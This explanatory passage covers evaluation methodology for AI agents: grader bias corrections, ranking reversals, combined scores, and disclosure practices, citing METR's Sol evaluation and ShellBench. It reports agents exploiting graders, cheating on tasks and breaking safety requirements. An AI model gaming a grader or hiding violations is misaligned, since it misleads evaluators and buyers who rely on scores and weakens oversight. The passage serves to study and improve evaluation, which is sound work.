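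A safer method for an evolving agent is to have people rate a random sample of its latest runs. Suppose the grader passes 85% of 1,000 new runs. In a random 100 of them, the grader passes 86 and people pass 47. Because the grader's pass rate is one point higher in the sample than in the full set, the human pass rate is adjusted down by one point, giving $47 + (85 - 86) = 46\%$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version that weights the adjustment to reduce random error. This method doesn't assume that the grader's old error rates still hold, but it requires new human ratings for each agent.

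These corrections estimate how many runs are good, but METR's three rules differ in what counts as a good run. METR therefore could not use any of the corrections to choose which horizon to report for Sol.

### When a ranking survives

Two agents, A and B, keep their true order if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both and is better than chance. The observed difference is then

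$$p_A - p_B = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B).$$

With the first set of error rates, a true lead of 10 points appears as 3.5 points. The better agent still scores higher on average, but detecting the difference with the same confidence requires roughly eight times as many runs.

The agents' ranking can reverse if the grader is more lenient with one of them. In this example, the grader's sensitivity is 0.91 for both agents, but B has learned to exploit the grader.

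| Agent | Truly good runs | Specificity | Observed pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0.44 | 77.0% |
| B | 50% | 0.20 | 85.5% |

B appears to lead A by 8.5 points although it is 10 points worse. Correcting both pass rates with A's error rates would still leave B ahead. Evaluators who reuse one set of error rates for several models therefore need to check that the grader's error rates are similar across those models. They may differ, because in METR's study of maintainers, GPT-5's code was much weaker in quality than that of Anthropic's models, so tests that ignore quality are likely to overstate GPT-5's performance more.

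The scoring rule also affects Sol's rank. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier METR evaluation. Sol's estimate is lower than that if cheating counts as failure and much higher under the other two rules. All of these estimates are too uncertain to establish which model is more capable.

The software around a model can also change its rank. ShellBench tests agents on everyday tasks involving email, calendars and receipts. In UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi software environment but falls behind it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. A ranking from one environment may therefore not hold in another.

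### One combined score or several

There are good reasons to combine measures into one score, since a buyer has to choose one agent and an evolutionary search needs a number to select by. But a combined score includes a value judgement about how much each measure matters. Suppose agent A completes 90% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 15% of runs, while agent B completes 75% and breaks a rule in 1%. If the score is the completion rate minus $w$ times the violation rate, A wins when $w$ is below about 1.07 and B wins when it is above. A company that considers a violation twice as bad as an uncompleted task should therefore choose B.

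An evaluator can avoid choosing a weight by failing every run that contains a violation, as METR usually does for cheating. This stops an agent from making up for violations with extra successes, but it treats a trivial lapse like a serious one. It also hides why the agent failed. If an agent scores 30% with three honest successes in ten runs, the other seven could all be honest failures, or two could be honest failures and five could involve cheating. In the first case the agent needs more skill, but in the second it may be enough to improve the instructions or close a loophole.

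A's separate totals also don't show how many runs were both successful and free of violations. The share is 75% if every violation happened in a successful run, and 85% if as many as possible happened in failed runs. A report should give the number of runs with each combination of outcomes.

ShellBench provides some of this information. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts, and in about 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result. The benchmark also runs each task three times. Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, a weakness that can't be seen from its average success rate.

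The best default is to publish the reward, the evaluator's judgements and the violations separately, with the counts for each combination. A combined score can then be added for a particular decision, with weights the evaluators chose before seeing the results.

### What a report should disclose

Readers need to know which claim the score is meant to support, how the evaluators scored disputed runs, and how much the result changes under other reasonable rules. METR's report on Sol gives all three time horizons, so readers can see that the scoring rule matters more than the sampling error. METR also publishes analysis code and raw data for its time horizons, which helps others try different rules.

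If the evaluators used an automatic grader, the report should give the grader's error counts and say when and on which agents the evaluators measured them. It should also say whether developers used the score to train or select the agent.

A report should identify the benchmark version, agent software, prompts, model settings and number of test runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 98.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model checkpoint, the agent software and the run. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will average about 2.3 points above the mean, so a report should not give only the best result.

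A report should also state who could change or block its conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the Sol report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Confidential evidence creates a similar problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR still published those conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they can see which conclusions depend on trusting METR's judgement.
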